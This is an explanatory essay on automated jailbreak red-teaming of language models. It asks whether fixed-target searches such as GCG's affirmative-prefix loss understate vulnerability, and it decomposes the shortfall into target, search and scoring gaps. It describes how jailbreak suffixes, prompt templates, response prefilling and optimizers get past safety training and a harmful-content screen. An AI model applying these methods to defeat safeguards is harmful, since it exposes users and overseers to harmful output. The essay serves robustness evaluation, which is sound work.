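# Do fixed-target red-teaming methods systematically understate model vulnerability?

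## How automated red-teaming searches for failures

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find out which inputs make it misbehave. In automated red-teaming, a program carries out most of the attack by writing prompts, trying them on the model, and repeatedly revising them in ways that seem to make a bad response more likely. A successful prompt shows researchers and developers a flaw to fix. If the program finds none, they commonly take that as evidence that the model is robust.

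The second use is less reliable because many of these programs look for a prompt that makes the model produce one particular output, chosen by the researchers before the search begins. A model that never produces that output may still produce something else just as harmful. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, warn that anyone who treats low attack success against such a fixed target as robustness might grossly overestimate how robust the model is. How seriously to take this warning depends on what the search does at each step.

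### Refusals and jailbreaks

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the string so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a response it draws one token, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over the $T$ tokens of the response:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

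A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Its output distribution assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a harmful answer with a probability of one in a thousand may not appear in a small test.

Safety training makes a model put most of its probability on refusals when it receives a harmful request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight chat model from Meta. It opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time, and none of its responses were harmful. The base model, which had not gone through safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the same instructions. When they forced the base model to begin each answer with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Much of the safety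 therefore seems to depend on the first few words of the response.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, with a lot of trial and error. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defines the task formally, in terms a program can use. A function JB takes a response and returns 1 if it is objectionable and 0 otherwise. The attacker tries to find any prompt for which JB returns 1 on the model's response.

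### The parts of a search

Researchers running an automated search must decide which part of the prompt the program may change. It could change any of the text, but often they keep the harmful request fixed and let the program alter only a short run of tokens after it, called the suffix. The program also needs an objective, which is a number it can compute for each prompt and try to improve, and an optimizer, which is the procedure that uses those numbers to choose what to try next. The search runs until it reaches a set limit on steps, model calls or computing time. A judge then classifies the model's response as harmful or not. The judge may be a person, a trained classifier, another language model, or a list of refusal phrases, in which case a response containing none of them counts as a success.

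The objective and the judge can be quite different things. The optimizer works on the first, and the published result comes from the second.

What the program can compute depends on its access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change any number inside the model. The other two levels are black-box, meaning the attacker can only send prompts and see what comes back. At one level that includes the probabilities of the output tokens, and at the stricter level it is only the text. *SlotGCG* (2026) instead classifies access to token scores as white-box, so an attacker in a paper's "black-box" results may or may not have seen them.

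The usual summary of a search is its attack success rate (ASR). For $n$ harmful requests, with $x_j$ the final prompt that the search returns for request $j$, Robey and colleagues' definition amounts to

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{JB}\big(\text{LLM}(x_j)\big)$$

An ASR of 30% means that the attack got a response the judge classified as harmful on 30 of every 100 requests. The figure depends on the model, the search and the judge, and changing only the judge can change it substantially. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and measured an ASR of 93.3% by checking for refusal phrases and 62.6% by using GPT-4o to judge whether the responses were harmful.

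### Why the objective became an opening phrase

The obvious objective is harmfulness itself. Geisler and colleagues write the attacker's goal as

$$\max_{\tilde{x} \in \Phi(x)} P(\text{harmful} \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the set of prompts that the attacker may build from the request $x$. The trouble is computing anything useful about this probability while the search is running.

Harm is a property of a whole response, so to score one candidate prompt, the program must have the model generate one or more answers and a judge read them. A search that tries hundreds of candidates per step has to repeat this process hundreds of times per step. To save computation, Geisler and colleagues cut answers off at 128 tokens during their search, though they evaluate the final ones at up to 512. In *ECHO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a harm score used inside such a loop must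 be continuous, fast, and tied to whether the response would really help someone do harm. They found that the available judges each failed at least one of these requirements, so they trained a small model of their own on 29,744 responses from earlier attacks.

A continuous score matters because yes-or-no verdicts can hide small improvements in a prompt. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 tries. A program that draws 100 answers will get only refusals about 99% of the time. If a slightly better prompt doubles the chance to two in 10,000, the program will still almost certainly get only refusals, and a yes-or-no judge would then score both prompts zero. Gradients don't solve this by themselves, because drawing a token is a discrete choice and no gradient passes back through it from the verdict to the prompt. The gradient can be estimated from sampled answers,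 but if those are all refusals, they contain no example of what to aim for. Geisler and colleagues say that before their 2025 work, the field had no efficient estimator for this objective.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) targeted only the beginning of the model's response, an approach that most later work followed. Their target, called the affirmative prefix, is a phrase like "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The approach assumes that a model that has started to comply will usually continue. They had considered targeting one specific harmful text, but saw two drawbacks. A request has many possible harmful answers, and the one the attacker writes down may be unlikely for that model. A complete answer also fits only one request, whereas they wanted a single suffix that would work on many.

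The target includes the restatement to keep the model on the subject of the request. Earlier work on models that also take images had found that targeting only the first token was often enough. In text, though, a suffix could make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, and the model would then answer a harmless question.

Later experiments by Qi and colleagues help explain why targeting a fixed opening worked. They compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers, and found that the two differed mostly over the first few tokens. After that, a safety-trained model continues a harmful answer much as its base version would. When the researchers supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

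The likelihood of an affirmative prefix is a surrogate objective: the search optimizes it in place of actual harmfulness. As a loss, a quantity to push down, it reads

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p_\theta\big(y^\star_m \mid q \oplus s,\; y^\star_1, \dots, y^\star_{m-1}\big)$$

Here $q$ is the harmful request, $s$ is the suffix, and $\oplus$ joins the two. The search can change only the suffix. The target phrase $y^\star$ has $M$ tokens, and $y^\star_m$ is the $m$-th. The model's next-token probability is $p_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its fixed weights. Each term is a penalty based on the probability the model gives to the next token of the phrase, given the earlier ones. The penalty is zero if the token is certain and grows as the token becomes less likely. The penalties add up to the negative log-probability of the whole phrase.

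Most of the loss can come from the first token. If the first token of a hypothetical four-token phrase has probability 0.001 and the other three have 0.9 each, the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 7.2, and the first token contributes 6.9 of that. Raising the first token's probability to 0.5 cuts the loss to about 1.0 and increases the chance of the whole phrase from under 0.1% to 36%.

This loss avoids every difficulty in the list above. The target tokens are known in advance, so scoring the whole phrase takes one pass through the model and requires no generated answer or judge. The loss has a gradient, and it can rank prompts even when they all lead to refusals. A prompt that gives the phrase a one-in-a-thousand probability scores better than one that gives it a one-in-a-million probability, though the model is unlikely to produce the phrase in either case. The drawback is that a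 model can open with the phrase and then decline anyway.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues paired the loss with an optimizer they called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. A suffix is a row of positions (the coordinates), each holding one token. At every step, the program computes the gradient of the loss at each position to estimate roughly which replacement tokens would lower the loss. It draws a batch of single-token changes from the promising ones, computes the true loss for each, and keeps the change that makes the prefix most likely. The next step starts from the new suffix. Computing the true loss is necessary because the gradient is only reliable for small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large one.

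The standard budget for a 20-token suffix is 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 scored candidates per run. Nasr and colleagues cite these numbers in criticizing such attacks as slow and expensive.

GCG mostly combined existing techniques. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked almost identically, but it chose one position before looking for replacements, while GCG considers all positions at once. In a test where the goal was to make the model output an exact harmful string, this difference raised the success rate from 25% with AutoPrompt to 88% with GCG on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and from 3% to 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

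GCG became famous because its attacks transferred between models. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on a few open models, then tried them on commercial models whose internals they could not see. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) credits this transfer with making the attack a standard benchmark. Convenience probably helped too, since the code was public and came with default settings and a set of harmful requests, AdvBench. Within about two months, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) had adopted the default settings and a success test that checked for about thirty stock refusal phrases. According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers who test a defence against an optimization attack at all still tend to run a generic one such as GCG unmodified.

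GCG is a common baseline, but its published success rates vary widely even on the same model and benchmark. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects results for GCG against Llama-2-7B on AdvBench and finds 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. Differences in set-up must explain some of this variation. For instance, the 88% comes from Zou and colleagues, who tested one shared suffix on the 25 requests they had optimized it for. When they attacked requests one at a time, they got 56%.

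Results on newer models are lower and harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues report 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and suggest that the search is harder on larger models. But they compared three models from three different developers, so the effect of size can't be separated from the models' other differences. They also ran only 200 steps of 100 candidates, less than a tenth of the standard budget. Developers may also have trained against this particular attack. *Sockpuppetting* describes this as likely, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) states that the latest models have better defences against GCG's suffixes. A model that has learned to resist one well-known attack will score well on it even if it has other weaknesses.

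The most recent broad survey, by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), catalogues 116 jailbreak attacks. It treats GCG as one representative of the gradient-based family and lists its drawbacks: it needs white-box access, the search takes a lot of compute, and its suffixes transfer less well to different architectures and to strongly aligned models. The survey also tests nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 50 AdvBench requests. With no added defence, GCG succeeded on none of the requests, while AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, succeeded on 76%. When 16 defences were tried, GCG's success rate was 0% with fifteen of them and 2%, a single request, with the other. Because GCG also failed with no defence, the 0% rates are not evidence that those fifteen defences work, and GCG is useless for comparing defences on such a model.

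Wu and colleagues tested the same two attacks on the same model a month later, using the full 520 requests and a different judge. Their results were nearly the reverse, with success rates of 30% for GCG and 0.58% for AutoDAN. Both attacks maximize the likelihood of an affirmative prefix, so the kind of target cannot explain either gap. Implementation, budget, starting prompts and judge are likelier explanations. Until someone separates their effects, neither near-zero rate is strong evidence about Llama-3.1's vulnerability.

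The loss is still heavily used. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents a library of more than 30 existing attacks, mostly descendants of GCG, and had them write better optimizers for the same kind of loss. One test attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for harmful content. The target was a fixed output that labels a harmful message as safe. Using this same target, the best existing method got 47.5% of 40 held-out requests past the screen, and the best agent-written method got 80%.

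## What makes a target fixed

A target is the output that a search tries to make more likely. It is fixed if researchers choose it before the search begins and it stays the same until the search ends. GCG's affirmative prefix is the usual example. If, halfway through a run, the model starts to give harmful answers that open differently, GCG's loss does not reflect them.

An adaptive target changes with the model's own responses. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that samples answers from the model in each round, scores them for harmfulness and other qualities, and uses the best one as its target until the next round. A score over many outputs also counts as an adaptive target if the search keeps re-estimating it from the model's answers, as Geisler and colleagues' search does.

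The target is narrower than the attacker's goal, which is to get a harmful answer to a given request. Almost every jailbreak search keeps the same request throughout, so a constant goal does not make a target fixed.

### Four meanings of "fixed" and "static"

Papers in this field use "fixed" or "static" to describe at least four different things, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

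Xiu and colleagues call an attack "static" if its target, suffix length and optimizer settings all stay as the researchers set them. This includes a search that optimizes a reward, as long as the settings don't change. "Static" is therefore a broader category than "fixed-target", since a search that optimizes a harm score may have no output chosen in advance.

A fixed target can also be used with an attack built for the defence under test. StruQ defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is processing. One test of StruQ is whether an attacker can make the model print a set phrase. Nasr and colleagues kept the phrase but used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against StruQ itself. Fixing the phrase loses nothing, because printing it is the failure that the test counts. The same is true of the message screen in *Claudini*'s test,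 where the fixed target was the wrong verdict. A fixed target becomes a problem when many different outputs would be harmful and the search targets only one.

"Static" can also describe the model and the loss, which in most searches stay the same throughout. *Functional Homotopy* (2024) calls this a static objective function and instead varies the model's parameters while keeping the target prefix fixed. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) varies the loss, switching between two or three losses during each attack on an image classifier. Two of the pairings lowered accuracy under attack by an average of 1.05 and 1.39 percentage points more than single losses did. Any wrong label counted as a success, so even the single-loss runs, which kept the model and loss fixed, had no fixed target.

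A static attack set is a stored list of prompts that testers reuse unchanged on new models or defences. Replaying the set involves no search, so there is no target or loss at that stage, and the people who wrote the prompts may never have had a particular output in mind. A static set can still be tailored to a defence, as when a company replaces the model behind its output filter and replays prompts that someone wrote earlier to beat that filter.

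Finally, an attack may be generic. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adaptive attack as one designed for a given defence. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) adopts this definition and calls GCG a fixed attack because it makes no use of what the attacker knows about the defence, not because of its affirmative prefix. Xiu and colleagues' attack revises its target every round but uses one global configuration on all 40 models they test, so it has an adaptive target without being an adaptive attack.

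Whether an attack is tailored also depends on the defence it targets. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from major machine-learning conferences. Almost all the designers had already tested their defences against attacks they described as adaptive, but they had often borrowed an attack that broke an earlier defence without reworking it for their own.

### One wrong class or any wrong class

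Researchers attacking image classifiers had to choose targets long before GCG existed. An adversarial example is an image with a small change that makes a classifier mislabel it. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured how much the choice of target class matters. For the average case, they picked a wrong class at random. They also attacked towards every wrong class and reported the easiest and the hardest. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they approximated the easiest and hardest cases with 100 randomly chosen classes. The first three rows below give the size of the change their own attack needed, as a Euclidean distance with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last row gives the success rate of an older attack, fast gradient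 sign.

| | Easiest class | Average class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change needed, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| Change needed, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Change needed, ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| Fast gradient sign, success on MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |

On ImageNet, the hardest class needed about seven times as large a change as the easiest. The last row is more worrying for anyone who treats a failed attack as evidence of robustness. A tester who ran only fast gradient sign would have found the MNIST classifier completely broken or completely robust, depending on the target class. Carlini and Wagner's own attack reached every class on every image, so the 0% came from using a weak attack on a hard target, not from a robust classifier.

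The order of the columns follows from a simple inequality. Write $C(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to image $x$, and $y$ for the correct label. For a wrong class $t$, let $d_t$ be the size of the smallest change $\delta$ that reaches it, and let $d_{\text{any}}$ be the size of the smallest change that reaches any wrong class:

$$d_t = \min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : C(x+\delta) = t\}, \qquad d_{\text{any}} = \min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : C(x+\delta) \neq y\}$$

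Every change that reaches class $t$ also makes the label wrong. The second minimum therefore runs over all the changes in the first, and possibly more, and adding options can never raise a minimum:

$$d_{\text{any}} = \min_{t \neq y} d_t \;\le\; d_t$$

The two sides are equal only when $t$ is a nearest wrong class. For any other $t$, the targeted figure overstates how hard the classifier is to fool.

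Tramèr and colleagues describe a convention consistent with this inequality. Researchers who propose an attack usually test a targeted version, because reaching a chosen wrong class proves that some wrong class is within reach. Those who propose a defence usually test it against untargeted attacks, because a model that resists those also resists targeted ones. Both groups choose the test that is harder for their own claim. A language-model developer who cites a failed search for one prefix as evidence of robustness has chosen the easier test. The judge reduces this problem somewhat, because it counts any harmful response as a success for the attack, even one the search did not target.

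The inequality holds for true minima, but a real search may not find them. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, show that aiming at one class at a time can find more errors than aiming at any wrong class. They tested both approaches on random linear classifiers with three classes, in a million trials with two runs per input. On inputs where an error was possible, the usual untargeted loss found one 96.16% of the time. Their method, which uses one run for each wrong class, found one every time.

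The untargeted loss fails because it rewards progress towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest. A run can start on the wrong side of the image and move towards a class that no allowed change can reach. In Gowal and colleagues' simplest example, half of all random starts do this, so two runs together succeed only 75% of the time. Giving each wrong class its own run ensures that one run targets the reachable class.

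Fixed targets can improve a search, but only if the search tries every one. This is easy with two wrong classes and feasible with nine, but nobody can list every harmful response to a request, let alone run a search for each.

### One harmful response or any harmful response

A similar inequality holds for language models. Let $H$ be the set of all harmful responses to a request, and let $y^\star$ be the one that the attacker has chosen as a target. For any prompt $\tilde{x}$,

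$$-\log \sum_{y \in H} P(y \mid \tilde{x}) \;\le\; \min_{y \in H}\big[-\log P(y \mid \tilde{x})\big] \;\le\; -\log P(y^\star \mid \tilde{x})$$

The right-hand step holds for the same reason as with image classifiers. The chosen response is one member of $H$, so its loss can't be below the lowest loss in $H$. The left-hand step holds because a sum of probabilities is at least as large as its largest term. The leftmost quantity is the negative log-probability that the model gives any harmful response, which *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) calls the oracle objective. The order holds for every prompt, so it also holds when the attacker finds the best prompt for each of the three quantities.

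The left-hand step has no counterpart for images, because a classifier gives an image one label, whereas the probabilities of different harmful responses add up. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible harmful responses, each with a probability of 0.0005. The loss for any one of them is about 7.6, which suggests the model is safe. But together they have a 50% chance of occurring, and the loss for the whole set is about 0.69. Even if an attacker chose the most likely harmful response as the target, its loss would show almost none of the danger.

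These comparisons are of loss values, and a high loss does not by itself mean that the search missed a failure. The best prompt for eliciting one specific harmful response may also be the best prompt for eliciting harmful responses in general. In that case, the search returns the right prompt and the judge scores it correctly. The fixed target causes a miss only when the two prompts differ.

The inequality also does not carry over directly to an affirmative prefix. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the probability of a prefix is the total probability of every response that begins with it, and some of those responses are harmless. If a prompt made the prefix 90% likely but the model declined straight afterwards, the prefix loss would be about 0.1 while the chance of harm stayed near zero. The inequality does hold among prefixes, since the loss for a set of prefixes, where any of them counts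 as a match, is never higher than the loss for a single prefix in the set.

### Hard cases

Zhu and colleagues choose prefixes to suit the model under attack, but they do so before the search begins. Xiu and colleagues note that the pool of prefixes does not change once the optimization starts. The prefixes are therefore fixed targets rather than adaptive ones, even though they differ between models. When a search aims for any one of several prefixes, the fixed target is the whole set.

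The attacks by Andriushchenko and colleagues are adaptive in Tramèr's sense but still have a fixed target. The researchers write a prompt template by hand for each model and use it for every harmful request. A program then randomly changes a few neighbouring tokens of a 25-token suffix, and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its response with a particular token, usually "Sure". Within a search, the template and the target token are fixed and only the suffix changes. For a different model, the researchers may rewrite the template, move parts of it into the system prompt, or replace the search with another method.

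They tested the attacks on 50 AdvBench requests and counted a success only when GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the response its top score. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the template alone never worked. Adding random search raised the success rate to about half, and starting the search from suffixes that had worked on easier requests raised it to 100%. The target token was the same throughout, so it can't explain why the search did worse without those suffixes. They also tried "exactly" and "certainly" as targets and saw no improvement.

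R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, was harder to attack. The usual template, with search and good starting suffixes, succeeded on 12% of requests. The researchers then switched to a template that contains an example of the unsafe behaviour, and changed the target token to "Step" to match it. The new template succeeded on 90% of requests before any search and on 100% with it. They changed the target as part of designing a new attack, but each search still used one target token from start to finish.

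These results count against the strongest version of the worry about fixed targets, since a search for a single token can expose failures on every request tested. The template probably helps by making the token more likely before the search begins, and by prescribing the form of the whole answer, so that a model that opens with the token is more likely to continue as the attacker wants. The same target could be much less effective after a bare request.

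Claude models do not reveal token probabilities, so this kind of search was impossible. Reusing a suffix found on GPT-4 worked on every request for Claude 3 Sonnet and on none for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's interface did let users write the start of the model's response themselves, and with that the researchers reached 100% on both. The opening was fixed in advance, but they had no need to make it likely, so this was not a search for a fixed target. (They also reached 100% on Claude 2.1, but the judge wrongly passed around 20% of responses there.)

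*Functional Homotopy* changes the search problem without changing the target. It keeps the same target prefix but searches across a series of models, so a suffix can have a low loss on one model and a high loss on the next. Better results from such a search therefore don't show that revising the target helps.

A human tester usually has a goal but no set wording. Nasr and colleagues ran a red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one prompt-injection defence and 178 on another. The outcome that counts as a win stays fixed for such a tester, but they can change both the prompt and the intermediate response they hope to get. For example, they can ask for the rest of a partial answer or address the reason given for a refusal. This makes the target adaptive even though nobody computes a loss. If the rules demand one exact phrase, as in the StruQ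 test, the target is fixed, but the tester can still try any route to it.

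## What it means to understate vulnerability systematically

A search understates a model's vulnerability when its estimate is lower than the true value. The true value has to account for every prompt the attacker could have used, including the ones the search never tried.

### Vulnerability as a maximum

Take one harmful request $x$, and let $\Phi(x)$ again be the set of prompts that the attacker may build from it. Write $H(\tilde{x})$ for the probability that the model's response to a prompt $\tilde{x}$ really is harmful, whatever a judge might report. The model's vulnerability on this request is the highest probability of harm that any allowed prompt can produce:

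$$V = \max_{\tilde{x} \in \Phi(x)} H(\tilde{x})$$

Maloyan's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, uses a closely related measure called local vulnerability, which is the highest probability of undesirable content among inputs within a set distance of the original.

Nobody can compute $V$ by exhaustive search, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens. A standard GCG run scores 256,000 of them.

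$V$ also depends on which attacks the tester allows. If the attacker may only append a short suffix, $V$ covers only suffix attacks, and someone who rewrites the whole request may do much better. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, raise the same problem for image classifiers. Researchers usually allow only changes below a set size, while a real attacker can use any change that people would overlook. In their extreme case, a classifier makes no errors within the permitted size, but a larger change that people would still overlook can always fool it.

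### A weak claim and a strong one

Let $C$ be the prompt that a search returns. Since $C$ is one of the allowed prompts, $H(C)$ can't be higher than $V$. A correctly scored search therefore never overstates vulnerability, and it understates it unless $H(C) = V$. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explains that the error rate on a fresh test set is right on average, while the error rate under a particular attack is "biased downwards" from the worst case.

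This is the weak claim, and it is trivial. It applies to adaptive targets and human testers as much as to fixed targets, so it gives no reason to worry about fixed targets in particular.

Even the weak claim holds only if the scoring is correct. Suppose every allowed prompt produces a harmful answer 5% of the time. A tester tries 100 prompts, draws ten answers to each, and reports the highest rate of harmful answers for any prompt. The chance that at least one prompt gives three or more harmful answers is about 69%. In that case, the tester would report a rate of at least 30% instead of 5%, even with a perfect judge. The tester could correct this by drawing fresh answers to the chosen prompt and scoring only those.

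The strong claim is that fixed targets understate vulnerability by a large amount, that the gap persists when the search gets more compute, and that it differs between models. A small gap would matter little, because testers could add a safety margin. If more compute removed the gap, they could run the search for longer. A gap of 20 percentage points on every model would make them all look too safe but wouldn't change their ranking. If the gap were 5 points for one model and 60 for another, however, the model that looks safer might be the more vulnerable one.

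Image classifiers provide a precedent for large and uneven shortfalls. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true risk and the measured risk a model's obscurity to the attack. They re-tested five published defences with stronger attacks and compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy in the original kind of test:

| Defence | Accuracy, original kind of test | Accuracy, stronger attacks | Shortfall (percentage points) |
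|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 75% | below 10% | over 65 |
| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 47% | below 47% | over 0 |
| Non-differentiable processing (ImageNet) | 15% | 0% | 15 |
| Random processing (ImageNet) | 36% | below 1% | over 35 |
| High-level guided denoiser (ImageNet) | 75% | 0% | 75 |

On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend had looked far better than adversarial training (training a model on attacked images). The stronger attacks almost completely broke PixelDefend but barely changed the result for adversarial training. This is not evidence about fixed targets, because the stronger attacks accepted any wrong label. Also, some of the defences had made gradients useless, and one of the main advantages of these attacks was an optimizer that works without them.

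As the last column also shows, a stronger attack gives a better lower bound on the true risk, and so a lower bound on the shortfall of the weaker attack. This kind of evidence can prove that a shortfall is large but not that it is small, because a still stronger attack might reveal a larger one.

### Target gap, search gap and scoring error

A shortfall can have several causes, and only one of them is the choice of target. To separate them, let $A$ be the allowed prompt that makes the fixed target most likely. A perfect optimizer would return $A$, while the real search returns $C$. Let $M$ be the harm rate that the judge reports for $C$. Adding and subtracting $H(A)$ and $H(C)$ splits the shortfall into three terms:

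$$V - M = \underbrace{[V - H(A)]}_{\text{target gap}} + \underbrace{[H(A) - H(C)]}_{\text{search gap}} + \underbrace{[H(C) - M]}_{\text{scoring error}}$$

The target gap is the vulnerability missed because the best prompt for the target, $A$, is not the most harmful prompt. It can't be negative, because $A$ is an allowed prompt and $V$ is the maximum harm over all allowed prompts. The search gap is the harm of $A$ minus the harm of the prompt that the search returned. It is negative when the search returns a prompt more harmful than $A$. The scoring error is negative when the judge scores harm too high and positive when it scores harm too low.

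For an example, suppose that only three prompts are allowed. The third column gives the loss that a search like GCG tries to reduce.

| Prompt | Chance of the target opening | Loss | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.51 | 5% |
| B | 1% | 4.61 | 70% |
| C | 30% | 1.20 | 40% |

Prompt B is the most harmful, so $V$ is 0.70. Prompt B almost never produces the target opening because the model complies in some other way. Prompt A usually produces the opening, but the model then declines or says something harmless.

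A perfect optimizer picks A, and a correct judge then reports a harm rate of 5%. A weaker optimizer that stops at C finds eight times as much harm. If the judge overrates the responses to C and reports 50%, the three terms are:

- Target gap: $0.70 - 0.05 = 0.65$
- Search gap: $0.05 - 0.40 = -0.35$
- Scoring error: $0.40 - 0.50 = -0.10$

They add up to $0.70 - 0.50 = 0.20$. The reported result looks fairly close to the truth only because a poor search and a lenient judge offset most of a large target gap. Correcting the judge alone would increase the shortfall to 0.30, and to 0.65 if the optimizer were also perfect.

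More compute can therefore make a fixed-target test less accurate. Geisler and colleagues note that the original GCG code includes an option to stop once the loss falls to a set value. In this example, stopping at a loss of 1.20 would give a much better estimate than continuing to 0.51. But the example was designed to produce this result. If the prompts with the most likely opening were also the most harmful, stopping early would only lose information.

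A better optimizer brings the loss at $C$ closer to the loss at $A$. In the limit it returns $A$, and the search gap disappears. If the scoring is correct, only the target gap is left, so saying that the shortfall persists with more compute means saying that the target gap is well above zero. A low success rate from a short run can't establish this, because the search gap could account for the whole shortfall. A higher success rate from an adaptive target can't establish it either, unless the fixed-target and adaptive attacks search equally well and the judge scores them the same way.

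Real searches do find prompts like A. Geisler and colleagues show a GCG suffix for Gemma 1.1 7B, an open model from Google, that gave the target opening a probability of over 60%. The model then completed the response harmlessly, so the attack failed even though the optimization had almost fully succeeded. This one case shows that the problem exists, but not how often it occurs or whether a more harmful prompt was available.

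The size of the gaps also depends on how many responses the attacker can draw. The figures above are for a single response. With 20 independent responses, prompt A produces at least one harmful answer 64% of the time, and prompts B and C almost always do. B is still the best prompt, but the target gap falls from 0.65 to about 0.36. A tester who judges one response per prompt is therefore estimating a different quantity from one who judges many, even with the same prompts and model.

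Many benchmarks don't sample at all. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests with its own judge, scores only the greedy response, and Geisler and colleagues follow it. The model takes the most likely token at every step, so a given prompt always yields the same answer. That answer is either harmful or not, so $M$ is either 0 or 1. For prompt C, the scoring error would be 0.40 or −0.60 even with a perfect judge. These errors may or may not partly cancel over many requests. If the greedy responses were all refusals, a model that complied 40% of the time under sampling would score as perfectly robust.

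Xia and colleagues made a similar split for image classifiers. They start from the true risk and approximate it in three steps. First they replace the changes that people would overlook with changes below a fixed size. Then they replace the error itself with a surrogate loss, and finally the best point for that loss with the point that a particular attack finds. The last two steps correspond to the target gap and the search gap. The first has no counterpart in the formula above because $V$ takes the allowed set as given. Their split has no scoring error because comparing a classifier's label with the correct one requires no judge.

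The paper describes the surrogate's contribution as perhaps the only one of the three that choosing the surrogate carefully can remove completely. It does not discuss whether the search term could be negative, although its definitions allow this.

### Consistent objectives

The target gap disappears if the objective ranks prompts in the same order as harm does. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. For a fixed target, let $T(\tilde{x})$ be the probability of the target output. Consistency would require, for every pair of allowed prompts,

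$$T(\tilde{x}) > T(\tilde{x}') \;\Rightarrow\; H(\tilde{x}) > H(\tilde{x}')$$

If consistency holds and no two prompts tie, the best prompt for the target is also the most harmful, so $H(A) = V$. The search gap then can't be negative, and further progress on the objective always makes the attack stronger. In the example above, consistency fails for every pair of prompts because the order by harm (B, C, A) reverses the order by opening (A, C, B).

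Tramèr and colleagues distinguish inconsistency from the more familiar problem of a loss that is hard to optimize. A better optimizer or more steps can help with a difficult loss, but an attack that uses an inconsistent loss may fail even if it finds the loss's true optimum. They list consistency as a theme in five of the thirteen defences they broke.

Xia and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and picks the class with the highest of three scores:

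$$z_0 = 0.2x_0 + 0.8x_1, \qquad z_1 = 0.9x_0 + 0.4x_1, \qquad z_2 = 0.3x_0 + 0.9x_1$$

Suppose the input is $(-0.5,\ 0.45)$, its correct class is 0, and the attacker may change each number by up to 0.1. The attacker maximizes cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct class. This loss is highest at $(-0.4,\ 0.35)$, where it is 0.975. The scores there for classes 0, 1 and 2 are 0.200, −0.220 and 0.195, so the network still picks class 0 and the attack fails. At $(-0.4,\ 0.55)$ the scores are 0.360, −0.140 and 0.375, so the network picks class 2 and the attack succeeds. But the loss there is only 0.964, so a perfect optimizer would choose the first point instead.

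The loss rises whenever the probability of the correct class falls, no matter which other classes gain. At the first point, more of the lost probability goes to class 1, which is far from being the most probable class. Xia and colleagues found signs of the same thing in a real image classifier trained to resist attacks. Some failed attacks raised the loss at least as much as successful ones. In the ten failed attacks that raised it most, the model's confidence was spread over several classes, with none dominant.

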